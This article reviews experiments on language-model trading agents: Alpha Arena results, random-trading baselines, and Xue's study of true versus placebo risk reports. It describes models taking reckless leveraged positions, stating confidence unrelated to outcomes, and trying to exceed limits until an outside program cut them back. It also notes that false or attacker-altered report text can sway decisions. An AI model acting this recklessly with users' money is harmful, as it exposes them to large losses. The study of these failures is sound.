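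Nof1 published one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades in full. With an account worth about 10,260 dollars, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at 108,026 dollars each, a position of about 67,000 dollars. It planned to sell at 111,000 for a gain of about 1,840 dollars or at 106,361 for a loss of about 1,030. A 1.5 per cent fall in price would have cost a tenth of the account. The price rose, and the trade closed at a profit.

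If the price moves at random, it reaches the higher level first about 36 per cent of the time, and the trade breaks even on average before fees. The model gave its confidence as 0.72, and if that was the true probability of winning, the expected profit was about 1,040 dollars. But Nof1 found that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

The profit goal alone can't explain the size of the position. In early tests the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 introduced leverage, linked position size to confidence, and rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions.

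By the end, only two models had made money. ForkLog (2025) lists these final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Reports differ on how much the losing models lost. GPT-5's balance here amounts to a loss of 59 per cent, while Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62 per cent.

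Nof1 ran a later round in which eight models traded American technology shares. Each model received 10,000 dollars for each of four two-week contests, including one with defensive instructions and one with high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the accounts together lost about a third of their money, and that only six of the 32 finished with a profit. According to ForkLog, the overall winner returned 12 per cent and made money in all four contests, so the other seven models had only two profitable results between them.

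### Luck, skill and recklessness

A final balance is a poor measure of how recklessly a model traded. In Nof1's trials, Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and finished first, while GPT-5 finished last. An investor judging only by the balances might conclude that bigger bets were wiser.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same six cryptocurrencies with similar leverage and frequency. Halfway through the contest, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, about 10 per cent of random traders did as well as the best model. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is

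$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

The models often held the same coins, so the true chance is probably lower, but such a result is clearly weak evidence of skill.

The halfway figures also show a risk that is missing from the final table. If Qwen's account was above 20,000 dollars and ended at 12,231, it fell at least 39 per cent from its peak. DeepSeek's fell at least 47 per cent. Both models finished ahead, but most investors would call drawdowns of that size reckless.

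A model can also lose money without reckless bets because it lacks skill, as happened in the capped prediction-market accounts that Zhang and colleagues studied. Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models write stock-picking programs using feedback from 2022 and 2023, then tested the programs on Chinese shares in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. One year in one market can't rule out skill, but a model that overestimates its skill will also bet too much.

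### Warnings delivered as text

If a designer can't change a model's weights, the nearest thing to a penalty is a written report of the risks it has taken. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested whether such reports work. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about an American share index, bitcoin and ether, using historical prices. A separate program reduced or blocked positions that broke its limits.

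In one version, the prompt included accurate reports of these corrections, rejected orders and trading costs. The placebo version had reports that looked the same but contained invented figures, and the third version had no reports. The table shows each model's return and its gap, which measures how far the program had to change the model's intended positions late in the test. A gap of 0.5 means changes worth half the account.

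| Model | Return: true | Return: placebo | Return: none | Gap: true | Gap: placebo | Gap: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

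With true reports, four of the five models came closer to the limits than they did without reports, and three earned better returns. Placebo reports led three models to plan smaller positions than they did without reports. Xue concludes that false reports can make a model sound more aware of risk without connecting its decisions to what happened, and calls this lexical rather than logical alignment.

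The returns are too uncertain to conclude much from. Gemini lost 30.8 per cent with true reports in one part of the study and 19.9 per cent in another, apparently under the same conditions. That difference is larger than the one between its results with true and placebo reports. The gaps are probably more informative, because they depend more on what the model planned and less on which way prices moved.

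Xue then gave three models false reports of repeated violations and large trading costs. Late in the test, all three planned positions that were smaller by 3.5 to 13.5 per cent of the account. GPT-5.5 and Claude also earned about 9 percentage points less. Gemini did slightly better, but only because it reacted to the false reports.

Unlike a penalty in the reward, a written penalty isn't used to train the model, so writing "each violation costs 500 dollars" doesn't ensure that the model will weigh 500 dollars against its expected profit. A software fault or an attacker could also change the model's behaviour by changing the text. A designer should therefore generate risk reports from the same records that the order system uses, and compare them with placebo reports before crediting them with any improvement.

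Even accurate reports can't replace outside limits. In another of Xue's tests, with 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 tried to put 160 per cent of its account into two classes of Alphabet shares, whose prices move almost identically. The program cut this to less than 10 per cent. The model's reasons mostly concerned each share's recent rise, and it apparently did not treat the two as a single bet.

### Where the recklessness comes from

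The evidence that the profit goal itself causes recklessness is the weakest. Asking models to maximise reward had no clear effect in the investment game, and telling them to maximise expected value made free betting less dangerous. But in a losing game the most profitable choice is also the safest, so these experiments can't show what a model would do with the 55 per cent bet, where profit and safety conflict. The first Alpha Arena can't show this either, because all six models had the same goal.

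The evidence is much stronger for the freedom to choose stakes, especially the freedom to choose again after a loss. Trading records also suggest that an agent's settings matter, since risk settings were linked to leverage in the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied. When the researchers replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models, they found no reliable difference in decision quality, although some models were much more consistent than others.

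The choice of model still affects risk, but how much risk a model takes also depends on the task. LLaMA went bankrupt most often on the slot machine when models could choose how much to bet, yet it had one of the lowest bankruptcy rates in the investment game. A designer can't assume that a model that is cautious in one task will be cautious in another.

The models also went bankrupt through many moderate bets, so limiting the stake alone isn't enough. On the slot machine, a maximum stake of 10 dollars combined with a rule that ended play after a total loss of 30 dollars would have prevented every bankruptcy, for any model or prompt.
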